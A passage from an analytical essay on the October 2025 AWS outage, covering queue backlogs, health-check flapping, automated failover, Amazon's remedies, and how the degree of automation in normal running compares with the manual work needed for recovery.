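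A simplified example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose the system can process 100 lease requests a minute, and a request is useless after five minutes. If 2,000 arrive at once, it completes 500 in time. The other 1,500 expire, and 1,500 new attempts join the queue behind them. If the system does not discard expired requests, it spends the next 15 minutes at full capacity processing them without doing any useful work, and by then the new attempts have expired too. If someone empties the queue and admits 400 requests at a time, each batch takes four minutes and the system finishes all 2,000 in 20 minutes.

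AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this situation and tried several other remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines, which cleared the machines' queues. Within 75 minutes of the first restarts, the system had leases on all its servers.

### When the safeguards made things worse

New virtual servers now started, but a backlog delayed the network settings they needed to communicate. The load balancers' health checks put some of these servers into service too early. The online shop's autonomic manager avoids this mistake by connecting new servers last. The health checks alternately failed and passed, so healthy equipment kept dropping out of DNS and returning. Huebscher and McCann had warned of this "state-flapping" in 2008.

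The flapping overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered automatic failover, which was meant to protect capacity but took still more of it out of service. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that day that engineers had identified the root cause at 8:43. They switched off the failover 53 minutes later, which brought all the healthy equipment back into service.

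Redshift, AWS's data warehouse service, had a similar problem. When the credentials of a machine in a Redshift cluster expired, software tried to replace the machine. No new machines were available, so the cluster stayed stuck partway through the replacement and could not answer queries. At 6:45 am, engineers stopped the backlog of replacements from growing, but operators took until the next morning to restore every cluster.

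Engineers also had to decide which work to prioritise when Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on demand, was short of machines. They held back background jobs in favour of requests that needed an immediate answer. They set this priority during the outage, whereas at IBM's Autonomic level a business policy would have set it in advance.

Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* concluded that automation caused the outage and made recovery harder. This is true of the DNS fault, the failover and the stuck clusters. But crowded alarms and unreadable identifiers caused some of the early delay, and these would have hampered operators whatever the fault's cause.

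### What Amazon changed

Engineers knew by the morning of 20 October that a race condition existed, but not exactly how it worked. Because every region used the same system, they switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. DynamoDB then ran on fixed addresses for at least four days, and up to eight in some regions. DynamoDB could run this way because AWS installs new capacity well before it needs it.

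AWS had a fix by 22 October. To test it, engineers built a mathematical model of the system's possible states, with help from Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant. Q also compared the model with the code that had been running and found some differences that mattered and others that were only simplifications in the model. When it searched the logs for the start of the outage, it picked out a failure that happened more than a minute later and was an effect of the fault. This still narrowed the search for the engineers, who worked out the exact sequence of events themselves. AWS turned the automation back on region by region between 24 and 28 October.

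AWS also promised changes to the systems that had failed later:

- Load balancers would have a limit on how much capacity they could remove during a failover.
- EC2's network system would admit new work according to the length of its queue.
- A new set of tests would exercise the recovery of EC2's server management, for which engineers had lacked a procedure.

Before the outage, AWS had already begun a larger change, dividing DynamoDB into isolated units called cells. It planned to give each cell its own DNS management so that one bad update could no longer affect a whole region. These measures narrow the automation's scope and add limits, but none requires a person to approve address changes, so the automation keeps much the same authority in normal operation.

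A year later, Brooker (2026) described in *Project C2* a method that combines language models with mathematical reasoning to find rare timing faults, and said AWS was applying it to DynamoDB and other services. Such faults tend to cluster in code that handles errors and failures, which seldom runs. The rollback record fits that pattern. Brooker also wrote that even agents with the most advanced models cannot diagnose and fix the problems these faults cause. This is a notable admission because AWS sells an agent for responding to outages, although Brooker was making the case for a different AWS product.

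### One system at two levels

In normal operation, the DNS automation fit IBM's Adaptive level, since it monitored, analysed and acted without approval. Operators could still ask for more capacity or a shift in traffic, but most of these requests came from other software. The automation was probably at level 8 on Sheridan's scale. AWS does not describe a report to operators on each change, and plans came too often for anyone to read them all. The table compares this with the repair of the address, using Sheridan's numbers in the third row.

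| Stage | Normal running | Repairing the address |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Automatic | Automatic alarms, and logs that engineers searched |
| Analysing it | Automatic | By hand |
| Choosing an action | About 8 | 1 |
| Carrying it out | Automatic | Mostly by hand, with some tools out of action |

The repair was closest to the Managed level on IBM's scale. Some of the later investigation looked more like Basic, because engineers had to match the timing of events in logs from three systems.

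A system's level of autonomy in normal operation therefore doesn't predict what people will have to do in a recovery. Google's cooling software is about as automated as the AWS system, but its plant can fall back on older controls by itself. AWS's engineers had to find the fault, work around their own tools and rebuild the records. The two companies had prepared differently for failure, which neither scale measures. The AWS outage fits Bainbridge's argument that operators inherit the hardest cases with the least practice.

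### Would manual control be safer?

Human operators could not have done the automation's routine work. If an operator needed one minute to update and check each record, a single pass through 200,000 records would take 3,333 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. An operator who made one error in every 10,000 records would also leave 20 records wrong.

Requiring approval for each plan would probably not have prevented the outage either. Plan 110 was sound when the Planner wrote it, so an operator would have had good reason to approve it. It did harm only because an Enactor applied it too late, and waiting for approval could have delayed plans further. A second check just before the switch would have caught the problem, as would a rule against deleting the plan in use, and software can apply both more reliably than a person can.

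Slowing the automation is a more promising idea. In Kazuya's transcript, Howard says that the race condition would never have surfaced if the Planner had produced fewer plans, and that most of the planned changes could have waited. AWS considered a slow process for routine changes and a fast one for emergencies. However, engineers would seldom use the fast process, so they might discover its faults only in an emergency.

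*Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) analysed 189 reports of incidents involving automation and found that people had to step in to resolve 75 per cent of them. The figure probably overstates how often automation needs human help, because companies have little reason to write a report when software fixes a fault before anyone notices. It also does not measure how often manual work would have gone wrong.

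Manual work had already caused a major outage in the same AWS region. On 28 February 2017, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an engineer following an established playbook tried to remove a few servers from S3, AWS's storage service, but entered part of the command incorrectly and removed far too many. AWS had to restart two essential subsystems completely, which it had not done in its larger regions for many years, and S3 took more than four hours to recover. AWS then changed the tool so that it removed servers more slowly and could not take any subsystem below its minimum capacity. After the October 2025 outage, it chose a similar remedy for the load balancers' automatic failover.
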